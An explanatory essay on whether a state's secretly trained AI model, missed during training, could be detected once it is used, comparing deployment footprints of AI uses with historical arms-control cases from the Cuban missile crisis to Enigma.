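# Detecting the use of a secretly trained AI model when its training went unseen

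## What does it mean to catch a secret AI model in use?

A covert AI model is a model that a state or company trains in breach of an international agreement and keeps secret from the other parties. Most research on enforcing such agreements is about whether monitors would notice the training. Monitors might also detect the model later, when the cheater uses it, and the value of that later chance is a separate question.

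Suppose two rival states sign a treaty that limits the computing either may use to train a single model to 10^25 arithmetic operations, approximately the size of the largest training runs in 2024 (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*). One state puts 10,000 AI chips in a building that it leaves off its list of declared sites, and uses them for a little under five months to train a model with five times the permitted computing. Satellites, inspectors and informants all fail to detect the training.

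Training a model leaves the state with a very large computer file that does nothing by itself. To get software, weapons designs or intelligence analysis from it, the state has to run the model on chips, using electricity, for people who then act on the results. Using a covert model to gain an economic, military, intelligence or technological advantage is called exploitation, and it gives the other state a second chance to discover the model after missing the training.

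### Training a model and running it

The file holds the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training sets these weights. A program feeds the model a huge amount of data, measures how far its outputs miss the target, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats. Inference is running the finished model, with its weights fixed, to turn a request into an answer or an action. A developer does most of the training once, but inference happens every time anyone uses the model, and an operator with enough chips can run thousands of copies at the same time.

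Training and inference both run on AI chips, which carry out huge numbers of calculations in parallel. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* explains that these chips far outperform ordinary processors at this work because most of the arithmetic can be done in parallel. Chips differ in speed, so researchers measure capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. If real training gets 40 per cent of that peak, 10,000 H100s complete roughly 3.5 × 10^23 operations a day, and the illegal run in the example takes 145 days. Those 10,000 chips are less than a thousandth of the world's stock, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put at more than 15 million H100e.

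The same chips can train a model or run it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause between two AI powers, treats serving users, improving models and safety research as competing uses of one pool of computing. A cheater can switch the hidden building from training the model to running it without buying more chips, but the cheater's research slows or stops while those chips are running the model.

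### Why monitors usually watch training

Verification means using monitoring and other evidence to judge whether a party is keeping an agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, distinguishes methods that a state can use alone, such as satellite images and espionage, from cooperative ones, in which the state being checked (the "Prover") helps the other side (the "Verifier") check its conduct. Enforcement, which means punishing or stopping a cheater, comes afterwards.

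Training became the usual target partly because there was nothing better to measure. Nobody has a settled way to sort AI projects into dangerous and safe ones, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses the size of a training run as a rough proxy for danger. Large runs are also conspicuous. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale AI work as the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months, which takes a lot of power and a lot of people. It counts 287 contributors in the published credits for OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Longer runs also give monitors more chances to catch them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports a statistical test on electricity use that, over a long run, catches most attacked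 runs within a day. But such a test needs power readings from the right building, and in the example nobody knows which building that is.

The chips come through a very narrow supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips, and that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need. A treaty body could plausibly track every new chip from the factory to where it is installed.

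Chips already in circulation are the harder problem. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, public evidence ties 15.7 million to a particular company, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that somewhere between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner. Intelligence agencies presumably know more than the public record shows. Still, a cheater who wanted 10,000 chips would have a large pool to draw on. A site of that size needs about 10 megawatts, roughly the level at which satellite detection starts to become unreliable. The failure in the example is therefore plausible enough to ask what monitors could do after it.

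Monitors could do little to detect a secret model's stored weights, which take up hardly any space and give off no heat. They could look for inference instead, but Scher and Thiergart call this difficult because monitors would have to know about all of it. The remedy they find promising is to stop a model's weights from ever leaving a closely watched data centre. That works only for models the monitors know about, because a covert model's weights were never in such a data centre.

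### The second-chance argument

The case for relying on use as a backstop needs four premises:

1. A covert model brings its owner an advantage only if the owner uses it.
2. Use on the scale that the advantage requires leaves traces.
3. Monitors can find those traces and recognise what they mean.
4. They can do this early enough to respond.

If all four premises hold, states can accept imperfect monitoring of training. How imperfect it can be depends on how likely each premise is to hold. The backstop fails if any one of them is false. The following sections examine each premise in turn.

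The safest of these claims is that a government must use a model to gain an advantage from it, but the claim has a gap. A government might secretly train a model as insurance, to be used only if the treaty collapsed. Until then there would be no use to detect, and afterwards it would hardly matter that training the model had broken the treaty.

The claim about traces depends on how much a state needs to use the model. The chips, power and people that a use requires, along with its outside effects, make up its deployment footprint. A state that wanted the model to do the office work of a whole economy would need a vast footprint, while one that wanted answers to a few hundred hard questions about submarine detection might need only a single room. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to large-scale computing, and they concede that it is not clear whether a frontier model has to run at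 scale to be dangerous.

Monitors may also see traces that they can't attribute to a secret model. If a rival's factories become more productive, or its laboratories have an unusually good year, the cause could be secret AI, but it could also be good management, luck, or AI that the treaty allows.

Wasil and colleagues ask that verification give "early and reliable warning signs", where early means before the cheater has gained any meaningful advantage. Detection in use can hardly meet that standard, since the cheater is already benefiting when the evidence appears. But the standard may be stricter than a backstop needs. The other party most needs to prevent a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to overcome all rivals. A state that learns of the cheating before that point can still act, even if the cheater has already made some gains. Warning time is the interval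 between detection and the point at which a response would come too late.

Gan gives a worked example of how short it could get. Two powers pause AI development while their stocks of chips keep growing, so the trailing country could close the gap faster with every month that passes. At the start of the pause, it would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. Two years in, it would need 5.74. Once the figure falls below 6.89 months, which happens at month 18.9, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to the parties. Gan's inputs are illustrative, not estimates of any real country. Gan counts the months from the start of the secret work, so training uses up some of them before there is a second chance to catch the model in use. If the window were 6.89 months, the five-month training run from the opening example would leave about two months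 when the model first went into use.

### Baker and colleagues on the effects of deployment

The closest published statement of the idea is a short passage in the July 2025 working paper by Baker and colleagues, most of whom worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. They write that open-source intelligence, the study of public material such as news reports and social media posts, could reveal signs of forbidden deployment through its economic, scientific or military impacts. This is one of 15 supplementary methods listed after the paper's six main layers of verification: security features inside the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

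They immediately raise the main objection, which is that by the time such effects show, the forbidden model may already have done damage or given the violator an unfair lead. They add in a footnote that effects on the wider world could come later still if the violator used the model only inside the organisation that built it, for instance to do AI research. They also note there that it may be hard to tell quickly whether even an obvious advance came from ordinary progress, permitted AI or forbidden AI.

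This argument has no historical case or estimate behind it, and its authors do not rely on it. They place a method on the supplementary list when it is very limited in scope or when a determined cheater could clearly get round it. The objection is still serious, because a careful cheater may first choose the uses that take longest to show up in public. But it applies only to effects that reach the outside world. The rest of the footprint (the chips, the power, the staff) exists from the first day of use, before anyone has been harmed or outcompeted, and whether monitors can see it depends largely on where the cheater runs the model.

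### Declared and undeclared computing

In Baker and colleagues' framework, each party to an agreement confidentially declares its large stocks of AI chips and what it uses them for. Monitors then have to confirm that the declared uses follow the rules and that there are no large undeclared uses. Each of these checks can fail in two ways, which gives a cheater four places to run a forbidden model.

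| What monitors must establish | How a forbidden model could run if they fail |
|---|---|
| Reports on declared computing are accurate | It runs in a declared data centre, and the operator reports the work as something else, such as a permitted model |
| Accurately reported work follows the rules | The operator reports it truthfully, and monitors overlook the breach |
| Declared data centres do no unreported work | It runs on declared chips in hours that the operator leaves out of the accounts |
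| No large undeclared stocks of chips exist | It runs in a hidden building, or on chips scattered over many small sites |

A state keeping a secret would avoid truthful reporting, so three routes remain. Baker and colleagues argue that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part, since a rational cheater picks the route least likely to be detected. They also note that several small violations on different routes could add up to a large one.

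A state that has trained a model in a hidden building already has a place that escaped notice for five months. If it runs the model there too, the monitors' chances of detecting the training and the use are far from independent, because whatever hid the training may also hide the use. Monitors are best placed to catch the use when it forces the state out of hiding, either because the state needs more chips than the building holds or because the results have to reach factories, armies or customers.

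If the cheater moves the model to declared data centres, monitors can use technical checks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint and a time for all data that passes between a data centre and the outside world, and requiring the operator to show, on request, that its declared work accounts for the traffic. The proposal explicitly excludes undeclared computing. Monitors have to rely on satellites, informants and spies to detect a hidden site. Baker and colleagues judge that methods that rely on people would probably be weak against a small deployment, because so few people need to know about it.

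## Have arms-control violations been caught at deployment after production was missed?

Past cases of governments hiding weapons from one another only partly support the second-chance argument. Of five well-documented cases, only one fits cleanly. In 1962 the United States missed Soviet missiles on their way to Cuba but found them at their launch sites while it still had time to act. In the other four cases, the evidence came from test flights, defectors or the victims of an attack, or the parties had designed the agreement around what satellites could photograph.

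### Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962

The Soviet Union secretly deployed nuclear missiles in Cuba. This broke no treaty, but American intelligence faced the same detection problem. Soviet ships carried medium-range missiles across the Atlantic without the Americans realising what was on board. Crews then had to set the missiles up at fixed sites with launchers, trailers and fuel trucks, where the U-2, a high-altitude American spy plane, could photograph them.

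The first chance to detect the missiles at deployment came on 17 and 18 September, when recognisable equipment reached the area around San Cristóbal in western Cuba, according to *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (Holland, 2005). The Americans identified it four weeks later, on 15 October, and their own decisions caused much of the delay. On 10 September senior officials had replaced long U-2 flights over the island with trips along the coast and short flights over its centre and east, because they feared that Cuba's new anti-aircraft missiles would shoot down a plane and cause an international dispute. Bad weather then delayed the flights further. The Americans sent a plane back to the west only after the CIA's director pressed for it and a Cuban informant reported secret work near San Cristóbal. Two refugees had also described large missiles heading west from Havana.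 On 14 October a U-2 photographed an area that the Americans had not covered for 45 days.

Discovering the missiles after four weeks was just quick enough. Analysts believed that none was ready to fire, which gave President Kennedy time to deliberate and choose a naval blockade over an immediate attack. Holland estimates that if the discovery had come a week to ten days later, some missiles would already have been ready to launch. A declassified intelligence report, published by the National Security Archive (2022), a research institute in Washington, lists all 24 medium-range launchers as fully operational by about 27 October. Soviet crews therefore needed a little under six weeks to turn recognisable equipment into a complete force, and for four of those weeks the Americans were not photographing the right part of the island.

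Soviet documents released by the National Security Archive (2013) show that nuclear warheads were in Cuba for 59 days, from 4 October to 1 December, and that American intelligence detected none of them during the crisis. They included 98 tactical warheads, smaller weapons for use against an invading force or the American base at Guantánamo. These stayed on the island for a month after the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, promised to withdraw his missiles, and then left on a cargo ship that aroused no suspicion. Former American officials learned of them 30 years later, when a Soviet general described them at a conference in Havana.

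The CIA had photographs of the bunkers. On 16 October its analysts called a site at Bejucal the best candidate for warhead storage, but they lost interest because it had only one fence and no obvious guard posts (National Security Archive 2008, drawing on research by the journalist Michael Dobbs). They turned to a site with double fences and guard tents. Bejucal was in fact the main depot, and American planes photographed the vans that carried the warheads on three days that month. American planners assumed that the missiles had warheads but discounted the tactical warheads, which would very probably have been used against an invasion, one of the responses open to Kennedy.

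### SALT I and the counting of silos

Ten years later, in May 1972, the two governments signed an agreement that avoided the problem of production by hardly trying to limit it. The Interim Agreement, which came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), limited launchers for long-range missiles, meaning silos in the ground and tubes in submarines, but not missiles in factories and warehouses. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, both sides promised not to build new silos for intercontinental missiles or significantly enlarge existing ones.

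Launchers were the natural thing to count because neither side would let inspectors in. The Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* describes intensive research into ways of checking compliance without entering the other side's territory. The solution was "national technical means", which in practice meant mainly satellites. A silo takes a long time to dig, stays in place and is easy to see from orbit, and a spare missile without a launcher is of little use in a sudden war. Each party also agreed not to interfere with the other's means of verification, according to the treaty text published by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

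SALT I is therefore not an example of cheating that was detected late. The negotiators chose to limit an object that would be easy to detect once deployed. This left much of what satellites could not count without a limit. The agreement did not restrict how many warheads a missile could carry, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the United States was then concentrating on fitting its missiles with several each.

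The arrangement was soon tested. In 1973 American analysts noticed new silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile fields, and silos for additional missiles would have broken the agreement. Soviet officials replied that these were underground launch-control centres, and the American government eventually accepted the explanation. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, nevertheless includes them among alleged Soviet violations. Both governments agreed that the silos existed and argued only about their purpose, which they had time to do because construction was slow.

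### Russia's 9M729 cruise missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Russia took over the Soviet Union's obligations but, according to the American government, probably began secret work on a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s. The government set out this account in late 2018 in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*.

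Russia concealed the violation by splitting its tests between two kinds of launcher. The treaty allowed a party to test a missile from a fixed launcher at any range if it meant to deploy the missile on ships or aircraft. Russia tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well beyond 500 kilometres, and then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Each test could pass as legal, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile of forbidden range. Russia was also testing similar, permitted missiles at the same site, and Coats thinks it expected those tests to serve as cover.

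American officials noticed suspicious activity as early as 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. They raised it with Moscow in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in July 2014. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty*, written that summer, suggests the finding may have taken six years because intelligence analysts disagreed about the missile's range, or because the early flights stayed under 500 kilometres and only a later one settled the question.

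Russia deployed the missile in December 2016, more than two years after the accusation. Testing had already exposed it, because a missile has to be flown in the open before its owner can rely on it. Deployment added a little evidence. In October 2016 American officials noticed that Russia was making more missiles than a test programme would need.

This early warning did little to help the United States. Russia did not admit that the missile existed until the United States published its designation in late 2017, and then denied that it had the alleged range. The United States tried meetings, economic measures against the companies involved and research on a missile of its own, then left the treaty in August 2019. By then Russia had deployed several battalions of the 9M729, and it kept them. James Mattis, the incoming defence secretary, had said in 2017 that the violation would not give Russia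 a "significant military advantage", which may help to explain the measured response.

Outsiders could examine physical evidence only after Russia fired the missile in a war. In February 2026 The Jerusalem Post carried a Reuters report on fragments marked 9M729, which Ukrainian law enforcement sources said came from sites in western Ukraine. Ukrainian prosecutors say that one missile fired on 5 October 2025, six years after the treaty ended, flew more than 1,200 kilometres. Russia had said the missile's longest flight was under 480 kilometres.

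### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since March 1975, bans the development and production of biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and, at about the same time, built a large research organisation called Biopreparat, which claimed to do civilian work. Together with the defence ministry's laboratories, it could have produced hundreds of tonnes of disease agents. Most of this work could stay indoors. The Soviet Union did not have to deploy the weapons where a satellite might photograph them, and it never started the war in which it would have used them.

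The first strong hint came from an accident in 1979, when anthrax killed people in the city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. According to the National Security Archive, press reports of the outbreak led American intelligence to go back to its satellite images and intercepted communications from that spring, where it found possible corroboration. The information had been in the files for months, but analysts saw its importance only once they knew where and when to look. The Defense Intelligence Agency's public booklet *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* later accused Moscow of breaking the convention, but Western governments still knew little about the size of the programme.

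They learned it from Vladimir Pasechnik, who walked into the British embassy in Paris in October 1989. Pasechnik was the director of one of Biopreparat's four main institutes, and University of Maryland lecture slides (2013) describe him as the first major Soviet defector from biological weapons work. Britain and the United States protested to Moscow in May 1990. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) uses internal documents to show that Soviet leaders decided to continue the cover-up. They nevertheless let Western visitors into some sites in January 1991. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation and ordered the offensive work to stop.

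A response was still possible after all that time only because the Soviet Union had not used the weapons, and the response may have been incomplete. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) writes that public knowledge of the programme comes from people who worked in its civilian half, that the official documents remain secret, and that parts of the programme continue in Russia.

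The case gives a rough idea of how long many people can keep a secret. The defence ministry's laboratories alone probably employed about 15,000 people. Over the 14 and a half years between the convention's entry into force and Pasechnik's defection, that comes to more than 200,000 person-years of secret work, with one major defector. If 300 people ran a covert AI project for two years and defected at the same rate, the chance of a comparable defection would be about 0.3 per cent. The comparison is crude because Soviet scientists could seldom travel and had no protected way to report a violation. But even at ten times that rate, the AI project would have a 97 per cent chance of avoiding such a defection.

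### Syria's chemical weapons after 2013

In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and ingredients. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention's inspections, oversaw their removal, and the last declared shipment left in June 2014. Inspectors soon found gaps in the declaration, but these did not prove that Syria had kept usable weapons.

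On 4 April 2017, nearly three years after the last declared shipment of chemicals left Syria, sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. That October, a joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. It also found that the sarin had most likely been made with an ingredient from Syria's original stockpile, which suggested that Syria had either hidden some of the material or lied about what happened to it.

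Chlorine attacks had gone on in the meantime. They also broke the convention, but they were much weaker evidence of hidden stocks, because any country may keep chlorine for treating water. Sarin has no such everyday use, so its presence alone was evidence of a hidden stock.

Detection came too late to protect the people of Khan Shaykhun, but the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base within days of the attack. It could retaliate because Syria's small amount of sarin was not enough to deter a strike. Russia vetoed renewing the joint investigation, and further chemical attacks followed.

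### When deployment exposes a weapon

Deployment was most revealing when the weapons had a distinctive physical form, their owner had to field many of them, and they could not be used until some time after they were set up. The cases differ a good deal on all three.

| Weapon | Recognisable from outside? | Needed in large numbers? | Delay before it could be used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missiles in Cuba | Yes | Yes, 24 launchers at several sites | Nearly six weeks |
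| Soviet nuclear warheads in Cuba | No, plain bunkers with little visible security | No, a few bunkers held most of them | Less than a day from the main depot to a missile site |
| Silos for intercontinental missiles | Yes | Yes, hundreds | A long period of construction |
| Russia's 9M729 | Partly, it resembled legal missiles | Yes, several battalions | Years of flight tests, but little delay once fielded |
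| Soviet biological weapons | No, many plants had a civilian cover story | No | Unknown, as the weapons stayed out of war |
| Syria's sarin | No, until someone used it | No, one attack killed more than 80 people | Very little |

The two rows on Cuba make the most useful comparison. The missiles and warheads were part of one operation on one island, and the same planes searched for both in the same weeks. The Americans found the missiles but missed the warheads, so the difference probably had more to do with the objects than with the search effort. Effort also mattered, since the missile sites were just as recognisable in late September but went unseen because no U-2 was flying over them.

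The record also includes only violations that were eventually discovered, so it makes detection look easier than it is.

### Do model weights meet these conditions?

Like the warheads at Bejucal, a file of model weights has no distinctive physical form, and it is much easier to move than they were. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) compares advanced AI computing with the subjects of earlier arms control. It places AI computing somewhere between missile silos, which are easy to tell apart from civilian structures, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. A large cluster of the chips that run a model is an industrial installation, but it may serve permitted research one day and a military programme the next, and a satellite could not show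 which model was running inside.

An AI agreement could copy SALT I and treat an undeclared building as a violation in itself. Wasil and colleagues suggest that it could also borrow the promise not to interfere with the other side's satellites. This would help find hidden computing, but it adds little to the second chance of catching the cheater at deployment if the model runs in the same building where its training went unnoticed.

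How many copies of a model a state needs depends on what it uses them for. A state that needs millions of copies also needs the chips to run them, much as each missile in Cuba needed a launcher, fuel and a trained crew. A state that needs only a few dozen copies can run them on far fewer chips, so its situation is closer to that of Syria with its remaining sarin.

Operators can also start using a model within minutes or hours by loading it onto chips that are already installed, whereas Soviet crews spent weeks at San Cristóbal. Operators can measure the model's abilities inside the building where they trained it, so they don't have to test it in the open, as Russia had to test the 9M729. A delay may come later, when the cheater acts on the results. If the model designs a better missile, someone still has to build and fly it, and monitors know how to watch for that. But if the model produces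 software or an intelligence assessment, the cheater can use it without a factory.

Daley argues that a system which finds a banned training run only after the cheater has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". The Cuban missile crisis is a partial counterexample, since the Americans found the missiles after they had arrived and still got them removed. But the missiles were large enough for the Americans to check that they had gone. The 98 tactical warheads were too small to check in this way, and they stayed in Cuba for another month without anyone in Washington knowing. A government caught with a covert model could delete it in front of inspectors and keep a hidden copy.

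## Which strategic gains need large deployments, and which do not?

Monitors who missed a covert model's training are much more likely to detect uses that change what a country produces, such as automating its industries, than uses that change only what its government knows, such as breaking codes.

### Seven uses and their footprints

There is no public record of a state using a covert model, so the ratings in this table are rough judgements about what each use would require.

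| Use | Computing | What else the state needs | What outsiders might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating an economy | Very large | Customers, robots, changes in every industry | Data centres, power use, the automated work itself |
| Mass-producing drones and other weapons | Small to large | Factories, materials, a small chip in each weapon | Factories, purchases, stockpiles |
| Designing weapons | Small to large | Simulations, then workshops and test ranges | Little until testing starts |
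| Planning military operations | Small in peacetime, larger in war | Staff officers, links to headquarters | Little until forces move |
| Analysing intelligence | Depends on how much data there is | Intercepted or stolen data | Almost nothing |
| Hacking | Small to moderate | Targets and a way to reach them | Break-ins, if the victim notices |
| Codebreaking | Small to moderate | A few specialists, intercepted messages | Almost nothing |

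Strategic gains vary widely in how much AI labour they need. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, written for the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) imagine a codebreaking project that needs half a dozen experts from different fields of mathematics. A state that wanted to replace 10 million office workers would need well over a million times as much labour from its model as that project would. It could hardly keep such a model secret, even if growth statistics showed nothing unusual, because employees, customers and suppliers would all deal with it.

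Drones need less from a covert model, because the AI on board can be tiny. According to *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026), Ukraine's military is deploying models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on chips roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200. A state that mass-produced such drones would expose itself much more through its factories and purchases of parts than through its data centres. But Ukraine did not need a secret frontier model to do this, so a rival that saw the factories could not infer from them that anyone had broken the treaty. The rival could still build defences against the drones without proof of a violation.

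It is harder to say whether weapons design needs a large deployment. Generous and colleagues explain why AI could make it cheap, using codebreaking as their example. A team of six experts, each paid $20,000 a month, might produce one promising idea a year, at a cost of perhaps a million dollars. AI could generate and test a thousand ideas in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, each idea costs 30 cents, so the search is worth running even if an AI idea is a million times less likely to work than the team's. The method suits any problem where answers are cheap to check. Their other examples are designing explosive charges and finding new ways to identify submarines.

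Cheap attempts can still add up to a large deployment. Generous and colleagues guess that adversaries already use, or will soon use, AI agents on large supercomputers to produce and evaluate tens of thousands of military breakthroughs a week. At 30 cents each, 50,000 attempts would cost $15,000. But if each one needs a detailed physical simulation, the cost could be thousands of times higher. The size of a weapons-design deployment therefore depends less on the covert model than on how hard it is to check the model's ideas.

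Turning a finished design into a weapon usually takes years. Generous and colleagues note that even modest changes to American nuclear warheads typically take a decade, and that the first Columbia-class submarine, begun in 2020, is due in 2031. If the cheater builds at a similar speed, its rivals have a long time to notice. But the rivals face the same delays. If they spot a new weapon five years before it enters service and need ten years to adapt their own forces, the warning comes too late.

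Planning and intelligence analysis leave almost no outside trace because the model's output goes to only a few officials. A general staff could compare hundreds of versions of a campaign plan inside the building where the model runs. If the campaign succeeded, the enemy would probably attribute the success to good generals. Intelligence analysis takes more computing when there is more material, so a state that wanted to process every message it intercepted would need far more chips than one interested in a few hundred foreign officials. Neither state would need to access its rival's computers again once it had the data.

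### How large a lead is decisive?

Whether monitors can tolerate these hidden uses depends on whether the uses could bring a decisive strategic advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom and sets the bar for such an advantage at "complete world domination". A government that could read all its rival's messages would be in a strong position, but it would still face the rival's army.

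Some experts nevertheless expect AI to reach that threshold quickly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects their statements under the name "dominance doctrine". These experts argue that AI that can do AI research will turn a small lead into a growing one, and that the leader will then use its superior AI to develop weapons nobody else can match. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the paper, thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. Generous and colleagues also write that a gap of several months might give a massive strategic advantage.

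If this is right, a covert model is most dangerous when it is hardest to detect. The cheater could run the model entirely inside its own building during the critical months, and the first evidence outsiders see might be a weapon that its rivals could not stop.

But many of the weapons that this school expects would be conspicuous. Amadori and colleagues list huge drone swarms, defences against nuclear missiles and automated industries with enormously increased output, all of which need factories. In Aschenbrenner's account of missile defence, robot factories build thousands of interceptors for every missile on the other side. The list also includes biological weapons, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and systems that fill a battlefield with false information. A state could prepare these with far less construction. So someone who accepts the dominance doctrine can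 still think that monitors have a reasonable chance of detecting the model's use, depending on which weapon comes first.

Amadori and colleagues contrast this with a "replacement doctrine", whose supporters expect AI to take over much human work without giving any one state the means to defeat all others. On this view, a covert model might bring its owner wealth or better intelligence, but rivals could still recover if they discovered it late.

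One reason to doubt a sudden victory is that wars use up weapons in very large numbers. A better missile design gives a state little advantage until it has built enough missiles, and meanwhile its rivals can build more of their own. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if AI spreads gradually through an economy, as steam power and machinery did in the Industrial Revolution, other states could probably keep up militarily by developing and adopting it themselves. Experience with hacking is another reason for doubt. Lohn (2025) observes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that cyberattacks played a fairly limited part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which gives some support to the view that they offer an attacker less than people had believed.

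If military strength depends on numbers, monitors are in a good position to detect the use of a secretly trained model. The cheater gains little from the model until it has spent years building weapons in places that satellites can photograph. The atomic bomb is the obvious counterexample, since the United States used two in August 1945 and had very few others. The argument therefore fails if AI produces another weapon that is effective in small numbers.

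Nuclear weapons are also the main obstacle to the cheater. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, would give a decisive military advantage only if it met two conditions. It must bring a sudden leap in military power, because rivals could match gradual progress, and it must defeat a nuclear power's ability to retaliate.

The second condition is demanding because the cheater has to succeed against nearly every target at once. Suppose the rival has ten missile submarines at sea, and the cheater has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. If the ten attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. At 99 per cent per submarine it rises to about 90 per cent, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance of nuclear retaliation, a risk few governments would take. To do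 better, the cheater would have to practise against real submarines and build enough weapons to strike them all together, and both activities take place outside the building that houses the model.

A cyberattack on the systems that control nuclear weapons would avoid most of this construction, but it would be very hard to rehearse on the real target without revealing it. Lohn notes that cyberattacks can fail unexpectedly and that a defender can make a tool useless with one or a few simple changes. A cheater that relied on such an attack would risk its survival on a tool it had never fully tested.

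The need to overcome nuclear forces probably gives nuclear-armed rivals more warning time, but it doesn't help countries that have neither nuclear forces nor a nuclear-armed ally. It also gives the cheater a strong reason to keep its project secret. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state might attack a rival's superintelligence project before completion if the state expected the system to cancel its nuclear deterrent. They think such a large project would be almost impossible to hide. If they are right about the scale, the most dangerous covert models will be the easiest to detect during training, and those that escape notice will mostly be smaller.

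A smaller model could still do serious damage through intelligence and codebreaking, where states have long experience of keeping an advantage secret.

### Enigma

During the Second World War, the Allies read a large share of the messages that German forces encrypted with the Enigma machine. Polish mathematicians first broke the cipher in 1932, and British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read Enigma traffic regularly from 1940. The Allies used the decrypted messages to find submarines, supply ships and army units for the rest of the war.

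The Germans might notice how often the Allies turned up in the right place, so British commanders arranged other explanations. When decoded messages gave the route of a convoy in the Mediterranean, they often sent a reconnaissance plane over it before the attack, so that the crews would see the plane and blame it. Officials also disguised some of the intelligence as reports from a spy they called Boniface.

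The deception worked even though the Germans could see the effects. German officers investigated their losses several times, considered spies, radar and other causes, and concluded that Enigma was safe. In February 1942 the German navy did add a fourth rotor to the machines on its Atlantic submarines, which shut the British out of that traffic for about ten months. But German forces kept using Enigma until they surrendered.

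The public learned the secret only in the 1970s, chiefly from *The Ultra Secret*, a 1974 book by the former intelligence officer F. W. Winterbotham. The Soviet government knew much earlier because John Cairncross, its agent at Bletchley Park, passed decoded German messages to Moscow.

The codebreaking at Bletchley Park suggests that a covert model would be hard to detect from its effects. Germany had strong reason to find out why it was losing ships, and had years of evidence, but it settled on the wrong explanation. Moscow learned the right one from an insider. About 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park by early 1945, so even a large operation may stay hidden if the people involved keep quiet. But they worked in wartime, under strict censorship and for a cause that nearly all of them supported. A peacetime project in breach of a treaty would probably leak more.

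To keep their codebreaking secret, the Allies could not act on everything they read, and arranging a cover story took time and aircraft. A state with a covert model would have to hold back in the same way, which would slow its gains and give its rivals longer to find the model by other means.

### The cryptographic discoveries of 2026

AI has since reduced the number of people needed for codebreaking research. In July 2026 the American company Anthropic published two results its researchers had obtained with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. One was a better attack on HAWK, a proposed method for proving who sent a digital message. It reduced the estimated computation needed to break the smallest version by a factor of about 67 million. The other made the best known attack on a weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher, between 200 and 800 times faster. Neither threatened any system in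 use, because nobody had deployed HAWK and the full version of AES remained secure.

The amount of computing the attacks used matters more here than their results. Each attack cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for using its models. Finding, developing and checking the HAWK attack took about 60 hours, and the researcher who supervised it was not a specialist in that branch of cryptography. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour, $100,000 buys 50,000 chip-hours, or about 830 chips running for 60 hours. The hidden building in the opening example, with its 10,000 chips, could supply the same amount in five hours. The attacks probably used less computing than this, since Anthropic's prices also have to cover its other costs.

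Human review was the tighter limit for AES. The model developed the attack in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct. They could not test it by running it, because even the improved attack is far too slow. A government looking for practical attacks could check each one more easily by testing it on a message.

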